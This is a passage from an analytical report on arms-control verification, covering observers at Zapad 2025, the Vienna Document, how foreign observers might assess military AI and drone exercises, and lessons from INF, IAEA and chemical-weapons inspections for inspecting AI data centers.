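Belarus first said that its part of the 2025 exercise would involve about 13,000 troops on the border with NATO countries. It later halved the number and moved the drills deeper into the country. After the cut, Belarus no longer had to invite observers, but Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) reports that it invited all the Vienna Document states, including Ukraine. Defense Minister Viktor Khrenin put the number of invitations at 56, according to *Khrenin*, a report by the state news agency BelTA.

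Most NATO and EU governments stayed away. Since 2014 they have followed a policy of "no business as usual" with Russia, which they tightened after the invasion and extended to Belarus. The *Statement by the HRVP on behalf of the EU*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also noted that Russian drones had repeatedly entered the airspace of EU members. A week after the exercise, Russian delegate Oleg Bushuev told the OSCE that people from 23 countries had come, including Hungary, Turkey and the United States. He complained that the rest had "simply ignored the invitation" (*Statement by Mr. Oleg Bushuev*, 2025). The Kremlin gave a lower count, listing 16 countries as observers and six more as participants, according to the Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*.

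The Americans attracted the most attention. Reuters' *US military confirms it sent observers to Russia-Belarus war games* (2025) notes that they had not accepted such an invitation since the invasion. Two lieutenant colonels went to a training ground near Borisov, where Khrenin told them they could see whatever they wanted and talk to people. The Belarusian defense ministry then released a video of the officers shaking hands, as The Moscow Times reported in *US military officers visit Belarus to observe Zapad 2025 exercises* (2025). An American envoy had been in Minsk days earlier to negotiate the release of prisoners, and the officers' visit probably helped relations between the two countries more than it added to anyone's knowledge of the Russian army.

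Foreign observation couldn't settle how large Zapad was. The Defense Post gives a total of 100,000 troops at 41 training grounds, but Bushuev told the OSCE that NATO was running several linked exercises nearby with about 60,000 troops, almost ten times the size of Zapad. His comparison implies that Zapad had a little over 6,000 troops, which is about right for the Belarusian part alone.

Bushuev more fairly pointed out that a Polish deputy defense minister had said about 30,000 troops took part in the exercise Iron Defender, while Poland had reported around 8,000 to the OSCE. Both figures could be correct, since only part of a big national exercise may meet the Vienna Document's definitions, but Russia can use the same defense for Zapad.

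### What observers add to satellites

A country with good satellites learns little more about the number of tanks by sending observers. But observers can report what people say and how they behave, including whether junior officers make decisions, whether the units seem well trained, and what the commander thinks the exercise is for. An attaché can also question a general and watch the reaction. Hosts can easily stage this sort of evidence for an afternoon but would find it harder to keep up for a week, which is why Stoltenberg's complaint about visitors' days mattered.

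Foreign observers matter more to countries that gather little intelligence of their own, because observers let a small state see for itself instead of relying on pictures that a larger ally may have selected to support its own position. Graef makes a similar argument about flights to monitor a ceasefire in Ukraine. If officers from several countries sit in the same aircraft, they are less able to dispute afterwards where it flew or whether the images are genuine.

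Between states that expect a war, however, observers become another thing to quarrel about, as the mostly empty seats at Borisov showed.

### The Vienna Document in 2026

The Vienna Document still exists, but Russia and the West no longer apply most of it to each other. Russia has stopped sending its yearly military data and no longer accepts inspections. Bushuev calls such steps "countermeasures" to Western violations, citing Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands, which have openly refused to invite Russia to the air base visits and other military contacts the document provides for. NATO and EU members no longer send inspectors to Russia or Belarus. As of March 2025, no state had used the procedure for unusual military activity for three years (Graef).

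In February 2026 Britain asked Russia what practical steps it would take to make large exercises less likely to cause a miscalculation. In June the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, presented a five-point plan that would replace the exchange of outdated figures with a shared, continually updated picture of military activity, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control*. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, would like states to borrow from the Vienna Document for military AI but thinks an official update to it is unlikely soon.

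Russia's position has hardened since. In December 2026 its chief arms-control delegate in Vienna, Yulia Zhdanova, rejected any independent role for the OSCE in future limits on conventional forces. She blamed the record of the OSCE's monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 (Sputnik, *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control*, 2026). Any new system that includes Russia may therefore need different inspectors as well as different rules.

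### China and its neighbors

China has never been part of the Vienna Document, and Asia has no equivalent that covers the whole region, only narrower agreements, mostly about borders. In 1996 China, Russia and three Central Asian states agreed to limit exercises within 100 kilometers of their shared borders, give each other notice and invite observers to some exercises. That year China and India also promised to tell each other about exercises of more than about 5,000 troops near their disputed border, a lower threshold than Europe's. Their agreement did not prevent deadly fighting there in 2020.

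China first invited foreign officers to watch one of its exercises in 2003, when representatives of 15 countries went to Inner Mongolia. In 2014 it signed a memorandum with the United States on notifying each other of major military activities, with an annex on observing exercises. Both parts are voluntary, which makes them closer to the Helsinki Final Act than to the Stockholm Document. That summer the Chinese navy also took part for the first time in RIMPAC, a large American-led naval exercise off Hawaii. It sent four ships as invited participants and an uninvited fifth to collect electronic signals from offshore.

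## What could foreign observers learn at a military AI exercise?

Foreign officers can count tanks, which can't easily be turned into something else after the visit. They will find it harder to see how much an armed drone does without a human, because that depends on its software. In one mode, an operator may have to approve every target. In another, the drone may attack anything its camera matches to a stored list. The drone looks the same in both modes, and a technician can switch between them after the visitors leave.

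Even when AI is built into a physical machine, outsiders struggle to tell whether it is there, how mature it is and what it is for, according to Romansky's *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (2025). What observers learn about a drone could also be out of date before their report reaches a minister. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) notes that militaries can update AI systems often, and that some systems keep learning while in use. At an American exercise in July 2026, senior officers said that drone technology and tactics were changing almost daily, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026).

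### Miotto's alternatives to observation

Nicolò Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, has examined which parts of the Vienna Document could suit military AI. Miotto expects governments to find its chapter on observing exercises too sensitive and intrusive. A state with advanced military AI won't want to reveal the system's faults to a country it might have to fight. Even a willing host would have trouble proving that its systems work as intended, because researchers are unsure whether anyone can test them well enough to confirm this.

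He supports this with a comparison to cyber exercises, in which armed forces practice attacking and defending computer networks. Research suggests that friendly states may announce these exercises to each other and even let each other watch. Unfriendly states are unlikely to do so because they want to keep their abilities secret, but they may still exchange papers on doctrine and on how they organize their cyber forces. The OSCE, which includes both Russia and the United States, adopted 16 voluntary cyber measures between 2013 and 2016, including exchanging doctrine and reporting vulnerabilities.

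The comparison with cyber weapons fits command software better than drones. A cyberattack often works only as long as the victim doesn't know about the flaw it exploits, so showing it to a rival could make it useless. A drone remains usable after a rival has watched it fly. Miotto allows for this difference and thinks states might demonstrate AI-equipped vehicles even though they would not demonstrate cyber weapons.

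He recommends borrowing three less familiar parts of the Vienna Document:

- **Defense planning.** States already promise to exchange their plans for equipment, training, doctrine and budgets. They could add what they spend on military AI, which AI-equipped weapons they are buying and how they intend to use them, and then discuss the answers at a seminar for senior officers and officials.
- **Dangerous incidents.** If a surveillance drone's navigation failed and it crossed a border, the state that sent it would explain what had happened through a contact point named in advance. The neighbor could also demand an explanation. States would keep a shared record of where each incident happened, what equipment was involved and what went wrong.
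- **Demonstrations.** A state that deploys a new type of major weapon already has to show it to all the others. Miotto would extend this to AI-equipped weapons, such as an armored vehicle that plans its own route and changes it on the way.

The incident procedure looks the most useful of these, because it would give a frightened neighbor an answer in time to matter. A budget figure shows roughly how hard an army is trying, but not what its drones do when they lose contact with their operators.

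### Showing the hardware and hiding the software

Miotto argues that a host could demonstrate an AI-equipped vehicle without sharing its algorithm, technical details or training data, and so keep its technological lead. This is right in the narrow sense that observers can't copy a navigation program by watching a vehicle drive.

But an enemy may care less about copying the program than about beating it, and the vehicle's behavior reveals a lot about how to do that. An officer with a camera could record which obstacles confuse the vehicle, how long it pauses before choosing a new route and which sensors it carries. An officer who sees a drone climb and circle when it loses its radio link learns how it will respond to jamming. The noise is useful too, and the Vienna Document lets observers bring voice recorders. At Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania in May 2026, an American platoon sergeant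 said that soldiers on patrol now have to learn the sounds of different drones, according to Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026).

A host could reveal less by choosing an easy route and good weather and running the vehicle only once, but visitors would then have little reason to believe what the host told them. From a viewing stand, a vehicle that plans its own route looks much like one that follows a stored route or one that a hidden driver steers by remote control. If the host keeps the software completely secret, the demonstration proves almost nothing about it. Miotto accepts that demonstrations would be limited in scope, and values them mainly as a sign of how a state intends to use AI.

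He also suggests that if a state sends an AI-guided drone to its border, the neighbors may care more about why it is there than about whether its software works. That is probably true in most cases, but in his own example of a drone that strays across the border, the software causes the problem. A neighbor deciding whether to shoot would want to know what the drone does when its navigation fails. A demonstration could show this, but only if the host let foreign observers watch the navigation fail.

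### Notices, markings and test records

In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre base their proposals on what outsiders can see. They suggest that states share information before sending autonomous craft into disputed areas, and that militaries have a direct channel for asking each other how the craft will behave. A state could also announce a rule on its own, such as that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon. Observers could watch a test of such a rule, but a ship that holds its fire on a test range might not do so in a crisis.

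Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show how much a machine does without a human. Pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. Observers can see those missiles for themselves, but they would have to trust a stripe meaning "a human approves every shot". Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that markings would be believable only if states had strong reasons to use them truthfully, and that a "level of autonomy" is hard to define for a machine with several modes. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems and caused accidents, so a foreign officer looking through binoculars could easily misread a stripe, and a marking that people trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than none.

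Limits on where autonomous systems may go would be easier to check, because radar can show whether a drone has entered a forbidden area. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarized zones, airliner routes and places where territorial claims overlap. However, a government may worry that keeping its drones out of a disputed area will weaken its claim to that area, and an accident would be most dangerous in disputed areas.

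The CNAS document on testing came out of nearly two years of unofficial talks among American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. Its 22 recommended practices include testing systems in conditions close to real use, checking that they can fall back to a safe state, and looking for new hazards before moving them to a different setting. It also recommends that governments publish parts of their testing process and consider standards for investigating serious incidents, including those that happen during exercises. These practices would give observers a list of questions that both Chinese and American experts consider reasonable. However, Horowitz and Scharre point out that a rival that learns to test its weapons better may end up with better weapons.

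Test records could also help when software changes after a visit. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, doubts that military AI will always allow inspections as intrusive as those in the nuclear field. She recommends that militaries keep records of tests, software changes and decisions so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. If the host had not edited these records, a visitor who saw them could check whether the drones at the exercise had the same software as the drones in service.

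Romansky, by contrast, argues that confidence-building measures can work without verification if they focus on behavior and communication, as hotlines and regular talks do. The argument works well for hotlines, which mainly depend on someone answering, but less well for observer visits, which must produce some evidence to be worthwhile.

In *Trust by Design*, a policy brief from a Canadian think tank, Marijan (2025) comes closest to proposing foreign observers at military AI exercises. Marijan suggests that states might exchange observers at international AI exercises or competitions, and lists inviting foreign experts to see a defensive AI system among the simplest early steps.

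Support for outside observation depends on how the question is asked. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina reports on five regional meetings that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research facilitated in 2025. Participants explored third-party observation as a possible confidence-building measure. They also played a game in which they had two months to buy a swarm of surveillance drones and could each vote for three of ten safeguards. Regular performance reviews were popular, as was a duty on the supplier to keep the system reliable. Independent third-party review was unpopular in every region, and participants in the Middle East and West Asia gave it almost no votes for any of the systems in the game. Some participants worried about confidentiality.

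The players were acting as customers in a hurry, so their votes don't show how they would treat observers from a neighboring country. But if governments hesitate to let a reviewer they have hired examine their drones, they are unlikely to be more willing to let a rival's officer do so.

### Forty drones and six visitors

Suppose an army invites six foreign officers and engineers to a three-day drone exercise on its coast. With 600 soldiers and no tanks, the exercise is far too small for the Vienna Document to require an invitation. The host has announced 40 armed drones, four operators and an area of beach and sea measuring 10 kilometers by 6. On the first day, the drones search for 24 dummy vehicles. When a drone finds one, it sends a picture to the control tent, where an operator must press a key before the drone will drop a practice bomb. On the second day, the host cuts the radio link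 to five drones, which are supposed to stop searching and fly home. On the third day, an operator orders the whole swarm to abort.

| | What the visitors could establish | What they could only be told | What they could not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | How many drones took off, landed and crashed | How many more the army owns | How many it would use in a war |
| Area | Whether the drones stayed inside it, if the visitors could see independent tracking | Whether a software boundary kept them there | Whether the army would keep that boundary in a war |
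| Human stations | How many operators there were and how long they took over each target | What orders and training the operators have | Whether another mode lets the drones attack without the key |
| Abort | How quickly the swarm stopped and came back | How often the order has failed in earlier tests | Whether the next software version will obey it |
| Staged fault | What five drones did when they lost their link | What the engineers expect after other faults | What the drones would do after a fault nobody had foreseen |

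A stopwatch would be one of the most useful things for observers to bring, because they could time how long operators have for each target. If the drones find the 24 dummies over 12 minutes, each operator has an average of two minutes per target, but only 20 seconds if the drones find them all in two minutes. Marijan cites press reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent roughly 20 seconds on each target an AI system had suggested, often only to confirm that it was a man. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders can't say how typical this was. However, the host controls the pace of an exercise, and operators who get two minutes per target on the beach could get only a few seconds in a war with many more targets.

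The visitors could also test whether the key works. They might pick three of the dummies at random and ask the operators to refuse permission to fire on them. If the drones hold their fire all three times, the key probably works in that mode. The test can't rule out a second mode that needs no key. The only obvious way to do that would be a full examination of the software, which the host would never allow.

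Observers could easily read too much into a successful test of the abort order. Suppose all 40 drones turn back as ordered. Even if each drone had a 7 percent chance of ignoring the order, independently of the others, there would be about a 5 percent chance that all 40 would obey. In reality, the drones are not independent because they run the same program, and an error in it could affect all of them at once. Seeing 40 drones obey in calm weather is therefore much weaker evidence than 40 independent trials would be. Repeating the test at night, in wind and under jamming would be more informative than repeating it with 100 drones.

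The staged fault has a similar weakness, because a host that chooses which five drones will lose their link, and when, can prepare those five. The visitors would learn more if they made the choice. The host might reasonably object that a fault picked by strangers could send a bomb-carrying drone into a village or expose a weakness the army wants to keep secret. As a compromise, the host could list safe faults, such as a lost radio link, a lost satellite signal and an abort order in the middle of an attack, and let the visitors pick one by rolling a die.

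To help the visitors detect later changes to the software, the host could give them a digital fingerprint of it, a short number calculated from the program that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a line. But the visitors could use it only if they were later allowed to check drones in service, and even then a mismatch would often be due to a routine update.

### Exercises with foreigners present

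Allies have had many chances to watch the United States try out military AI, usually as participants. The arrangements for this are older than current AI systems. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists 11 countries, including Australia, France and Sweden, that have agreements with the United States on testing military equipment. Under these agreements, countries can pay to use each other's test sites, and the Pentagon can send staff to work at foreign ones. Stanley-Lockman argues that allies have more reason to trust an AI system if it works predictably at an unfamiliar site.

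Allies could see a great deal at Project Convergence-Capstone 6, an exercise held in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand tried more than 90 technologies, military formations and ideas, including AI-enabled command systems and driverless trucks. Batteries performed poorly in heat that reached about 50 degrees Celsius, and one drone reportedly malfunctioned in an early test. Knowing about these problems would have been valuable to a rival, but it could also have learned of them from newspaper reports.

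At African Lion 2026 in Morocco, American forces used AI to choose targets while training with 30 partner nations. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes an operations center in Agadir where staff used Maven, a Pentagon system that sifts battlefield data and can suggest targets. In one drill, a human approved the target and ordered artillery to fire. American Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said the decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

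An observer on the firing range would have missed all of this, because Agadir was hundreds of miles away and the shells would have landed the same way no matter who had chosen the target. An observer in Agadir could have timed the decision and seen a human approve it. But when CBS asked about systems that attack without human approval, Leonguerrero said they already exist and would not say whether any real operation had used them. A foreign officer probably would not be told more than an American television crew was.

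Other exercises are less relevant than they sound. At Project Flytrap, nearly 1,000 American and allied personnel tested more than 20 systems and sometimes flew tens of drones at once, but Military Times does not report how autonomous the drones were. Drone Crucible brought together teams from Ukraine, the United States, Britain, Germany and Latvia in Bavaria in November 2026, but it was largely a test of human piloting, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian troops share battlefield drone expertise with 4 NATO allies* (2026).

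Rivals have had much less access. The best recent example of rival officers at an exercise is the American visit to Zapad 2025 in Belarus, and AI seems to have played little part in what they saw. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, reports that Russian and Belarusian forces made extensive use of unmanned systems. It also reports that both countries stressed the need to develop AI for their command systems, but that is poor evidence that anyone was using it. The two Americans were military attachés. They got "the best places" on the viewing platform, according to Meduza's *Putin in uniform, U.S. observers and Z bloggers reactions* (2025), but the host chose those places.

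No government seems to have invited a rival to watch its forces use AI. This fits Miotto's prediction that friendly states will accept intrusive measures and unfriendly ones will refuse. But a handful of exercises over two years is weak evidence, and rivals may not have been invited because none asked to attend.

### When a display does harm

Miotto thinks states may agree to demonstrations because they like to show their adversaries how far their defenses have advanced. This motive makes demonstrations more likely but also less likely to reassure anyone, since a neighbor that watches 40 drones destroy 24 dummies in 12 minutes may respond by buying more drones of its own.

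Zapad 2025 was partly a display. Russia wanted to show that it could keep training normally and modernize its forces while fighting a large war, according to *During the strategic exercise Zapad 2025 Russia applied lessons learned in Ukraine*, by Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD). Belarus told foreign visitors that it had nothing to hide, and also announced that its forces had trained with Russia's new Oreshnik missile, Euromaidan Press' *US military officers attend Zapad-2025 exercises in Belarus* (2025) reported. Russia may also have exaggerated the size of the exercise. President Putin claimed when he visited that 100,000 troops were taking part, but VSD estimated that up to 30,000 did.

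Companies have their own reasons to exaggerate. More than a dozen defense contractors showed their products at African Lion while competing for contracts. A foreign observer who mistook a sales demonstration for normal performance would overestimate the American army.

A host can also mislead by appearing more restrained than it is. An army that plans to let its drones attack without human approval could easily require approval during a three-day exercise. This may be more dangerous than exaggerating the number of troops or drones, because other sources are less likely to expose it. Intelligence agencies and satellite images can correct an inflated count, but the images can't show whether a drone needs human approval to attack.

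A less scripted exercise would make both kinds of deception harder. In the Mojave exercise, a trained opposing force could act freely, and Brigadier Karen Peek, a British commander, said this made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation. Observers who see some failures also have more reason to believe that the successes are real.

A host that mainly wants to reassure its neighbors could leave out the bombing and spend the three days on refused targets, broken radio links and abort orders. Visitors would learn less about what the drones can destroy and more about how the army stops them. They would also learn what the drones do under jamming. An enemy could use that information, so the host would have to weigh that risk against the danger of leaving its neighbors afraid.

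## How do inspectors work inside secret sites, and what does access give away?

For decades governments have let foreign inspectors work at missile factories, nuclear plants and chemical works, all of which hold secrets unrelated to the treaty being verified. These inspectors have more rights than observers, but the rules for their visits had to let them answer a narrow question without learning much else. A data center would need similar rules.

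### The gates of Votkinsk and Magna

For almost thirteen years, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city of 100,000 people. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors did the same job at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Inspectors could watch the gates day and night and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history that the Federation of American Scientists put online.

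The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile, which the Votkinsk factory used to assemble, but not the SS-25, which it still assembled. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. The Americans had to tell them apart by the second stage, which was 20 centimeters longer on an SS-25 (3.07 meters versus 2.87) but hidden inside the canister.

The treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS reproduces, set out what should happen when a vehicle left the factory:

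1. The Soviet side announced any shipment large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage, and declared whether it contained a missile of that size.
2. The Americans could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light, it drove on.
3. If a vehicle was big enough but supposedly held no such missile, the Soviet side had to show that nothing inside could be an SS-20.
4. If it did hold a missile, the Americans could measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also look inside an open canister.

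Opening eight canisters a year would not have caught much cheating on its own. If the factory had shipped 80 missiles in a year and four were SS-20s, inspectors opening eight canisters at random would have had about a 35 percent chance of finding at least one SS-20. X-raying every canister could have found all four, which helps explain why, according to FAS, the U.S. government regarded its scanner, CargoScan, as critical.

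The protocol also controlled what inspectors brought in and took home. The host examined their equipment on arrival to make sure it could not be used for anything unrelated to the treaty. The two sides then stored it behind locks that neither could open alone. On most short visits to other missile sites, inspectors could not operate their own cameras. An escort from the host country used an instant camera to take the pictures they asked for, and each side got a print, so the host knew exactly which pictures the inspectors had.

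CargoScan offered no such certainty, because a tape of its X-ray images might have shown more of the SS-25, one of the most modern Soviet missiles, than the length of one stage. In February 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about the system's X-ray safety, operating procedures and storage of data on magnetic tape, according to FAS. They were still getting used to having 30 Americans at the gate of a secret factory, according to The Moscow Times (2015).

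On 1 March the Soviets refused to send a railcar through the scanner. The car stood under constant watch in a building in the American compound for eight days. The Soviets then opened the missile's canister for the Americans and took the missile away. Two more missiles left unscanned the same day. The U.S. secretary of state protested, experts from both governments spent five days at the factory working out new procedures, and the scanner was running by the end of the month.

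INF inspections ended in 2001. By then Americans were also monitoring Votkinsk under START, a 1991 treaty on long-range missiles. START did not allow X-ray imaging, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The monitors measured canisters and recorded a number inscribed on each missile. Counting missiles probably mattered more than seeing inside them, because START limited how many each side could have.

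### Nuclear accounts, cameras and seals

The IAEA has far too many sites to station 30 people at each. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Its work starts with bookkeeping. Under the IAEA's model agreement, which FAS also reproduces, a state divides its nuclear plants into areas and records the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one. Inspectors check the records and make their own measurements. They then calculate:

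material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 kilograms left, but the inspectors find 517. If their measurements are accurate only to within 4 kilograms, the 3-kilogram difference may be measurement error. The agreement therefore requires the IAEA to report the margin of error along with the amount unaccounted for.

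Cameras and seals help inspectors keep track of nuclear material between visits. According to the IAEA, a camera in a tamper-indicating case can record a reactor being refueled, which can take weeks. It either transmits the data or stores it for an inspector to review. An inspector may check months or years later whether a seal is intact. The IAEA calls the result "continuity of knowledge", meaning it has followed the material without a gap.

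The IAEA has lost that continuity in Iran. Before the war of 2026, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. In June 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* reported that by September inspectors had done no fieldwork in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors would know from a broken seal that someone had opened a container, but not where the uranium had gone.

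The state also gives inspectors a description of a plant's design, including its layout, its capacity and the route nuclear material takes through it. Inspectors can visit the plant to check this description, and they use it to choose "strategic points", where measurements will account for the material. On routine inspections, they can visit only those points and look at the records.

The model agreement protects commercial secrets in several other ways. The IAEA may ask only for the information it needs. If a drawing is especially sensitive, inspectors can study it in the country without taking a copy to Vienna. A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat call this area a "black-box", because inspectors normally stay out of it on routine visits, though they can still compare what goes in with what comes out.

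Inspectors' time is also limited. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √*E* person-days, where *E* is the larger of the plant's stock and yearly throughput in kilograms, though the maximum can't fall below one and a half person-years. When *E* is 400 kilograms, the maximum is 600 person-days, and quadrupling *E* only doubles it.

Governments still worried that inspections would help their commercial rivals. The United States offered to accept IAEA safeguards partly to show that inspections would not put other countries at a disadvantage or expose their companies' secrets. The offer was critical to persuading Germany and Japan to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to a State Department analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. A country that leads in AI might have to make a similar offer before others would open their data centers.

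After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a secret Iraqi nuclear program, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. It gives inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for some buildings at a site they are already visiting. In return, a host can ask for managed access, which lets it shroud or withhold secrets unrelated to the question the inspectors are trying to answer. But it can't use this to stop them from answering the question.

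### The chemical inspection nobody has demanded

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for inspecting a site whose owner objects. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a visit to any place in another member's territory where it suspects a breach. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and has no right to refuse. Only the governing council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

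The host can keep the inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they land. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a legal product. In a sensitive complex, it can have them pick a certain number of buildings at random. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the room isn't used for banned work.

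No member has ever demanded such an inspection. In 2003 member states asked the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, to stay ready for one, and OPCW (2025) still cites that request. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, write that states tend not to use challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. A government may also hesitate to accuse another because the inspectors might find nothing. The threat of a challenge may still have deterred some cheating, but no one can tell how much.

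Syria shows what the ordinary procedures missed. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons program, which the OPCW was thought to have finished eliminating by 2016. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, investigators later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Inspectors progressed much faster after a new Syrian government promised full cooperation in 2025. From March of that year they visited 20 locations and took 19 samples, and in January 2026 Syrian officials handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages (OPCW, 2026). At least two of the locations may be sites Syria should have declared. A UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred others may also have been involved in the old program (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

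The new government had little reason to protect its predecessor's secrets, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how a government would behave if its own program were at stake.

### Who inspects whom

When a treaty is between two countries, they usually inspect each other, as at Votkinsk and Magna. Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured how common this is, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties used their own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Institutions such as the IAEA supplied the inspectors 4.9 percent of the time in bilateral treaties and 47.4 percent of the time in multilateral ones.

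Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send back data, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors from rival states. Provisions on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other intelligence systems, appeared mostly in bilateral treaties. Bilateral treaties contained all ten clauses that forbid interfering with these systems and all seven bans on concealment.

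These figures are associations, so they don't show that adding more parties to a treaty causes it to rely on institutions or cameras, or that either kind of inspector catches more cheating. Many of the bilateral treaties were between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both had spy satellites and were limiting missiles that satellites could see. The number of parties, the type of weapon and the parties' wealth all changed together. Several of the 99 mechanisms also come from the same treaty, so they are not 99 independent choices. Rivals can use plenty of equipment when a treaty calls for it, as the scales, sensors and X-ray machine at Votkinsk show.

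If an agreement between the United States and China followed the bilateral pattern, each country would send its own officials into the other's data centers. A host worried about secrets would find this harder to accept than inspection by an international agency. American inspectors at Votkinsk reported to Washington, whereas the IAEA's model agreement bars the agency from sharing what it learns with other states, apart from limited reports to its governing board.

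International inspectors can take secrets with them when they change jobs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits how long its staff can stay, usually to seven years. An AI inspectorate with similar rules would keep losing people who had seen inside several competing companies, and those companies would be their obvious next employers. INF inspectors had to keep what they learned confidential even after their assignments ended, but engineers under the same rule would probably still remember the useful ideas they had seen.

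### Why honest hosts refuse

In January 1999, a few weeks after American and British forces bombed Iraq, American officials acknowledged that U.S. intelligence agents had worked undercover on the UN teams inspecting Iraqi weapons sites. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this kind of danger helps explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's account of their argument, a state will not limit its own weapons unless it can see that its rival is doing the same. But the access it needs may also reveal weaknesses in the rival that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for the verifier and acceptable to the host. That level is hardest to find when satellites can't show whether the host is complying and inspectors have to enter places where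 permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

A host that has kept every promise may still refuse inspectors to protect legitimate military secrets. A refusal should therefore raise less suspicion at a site full of such secrets than at an empty warehouse.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. If it is deeply integrated, inspectors looking for weapons will also see a lot of unrelated business. Daley illustrates the extremes with missiles in silos and biotechnology and places the largest AI clusters between them.

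| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How integrated is it in industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Usually, because a silo has an obvious purpose | Little |
| Biotechnology | Often not, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons | Deeply |
| Large AI data centers | Rarely from outside, though the site itself is easy to recognize | Deeply, because one cluster can serve companies, scientists, spies and armed forces |

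Daley's middle position is reasonable if the problem is finding the site, because a large cluster uses a lot of power and its chips come from a few suppliers. But inspectors may still find it hard to tell what the site is used for. On the two variables, a data center looks much closer to biotechnology than to a missile silo.

A limit on compute would avoid part of this problem, because inspectors could check the size of a training run without deciding whether its purpose was military. But data centers would be just as integrated in industry, so inspectors would still have to visit a building where a company keeps its most valuable products and perhaps does secret work for its government.

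### Better monitoring, better spying

Daley argues that improved technology can make the problem worse, even if it lets verifiers learn more from less access. Software that finds signs of a forbidden training run can use the same data to infer things that are none of the verifier's business.

A series of simple reports on chip use could reveal how often a company starts a new experiment. Outages in those reports could show how reliable a country's computing is. A verifier could combine the reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store everything and analyze it again in five years with better software. The host would therefore have to consider what its rival might learn from the data later, as well as what it can learn now.

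Better analysis software can reduce the data a verifier needs and still leave the verifier and host unable to agree on how much to share. For example, a verifier might need at least 10 power readings a day to be confident that a site is keeping to an agreement, while the host company will tolerate up to 20. They can settle on any number from 10 to 20. If better software lets the verifier reach the same confidence with 5 readings, but also makes it possible to work out the company's research schedule from 4, the host will accept no more than 3, which is too few for the verifier.

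Daley expects such problems to reinforce themselves. A host that fears spying will release less data, which leaves the verifier less certain. The verifier or its critics at home will then demand more access, as critics did over nuclear testing in the early 1960s. Those demands will give the host more reason to fear spying.

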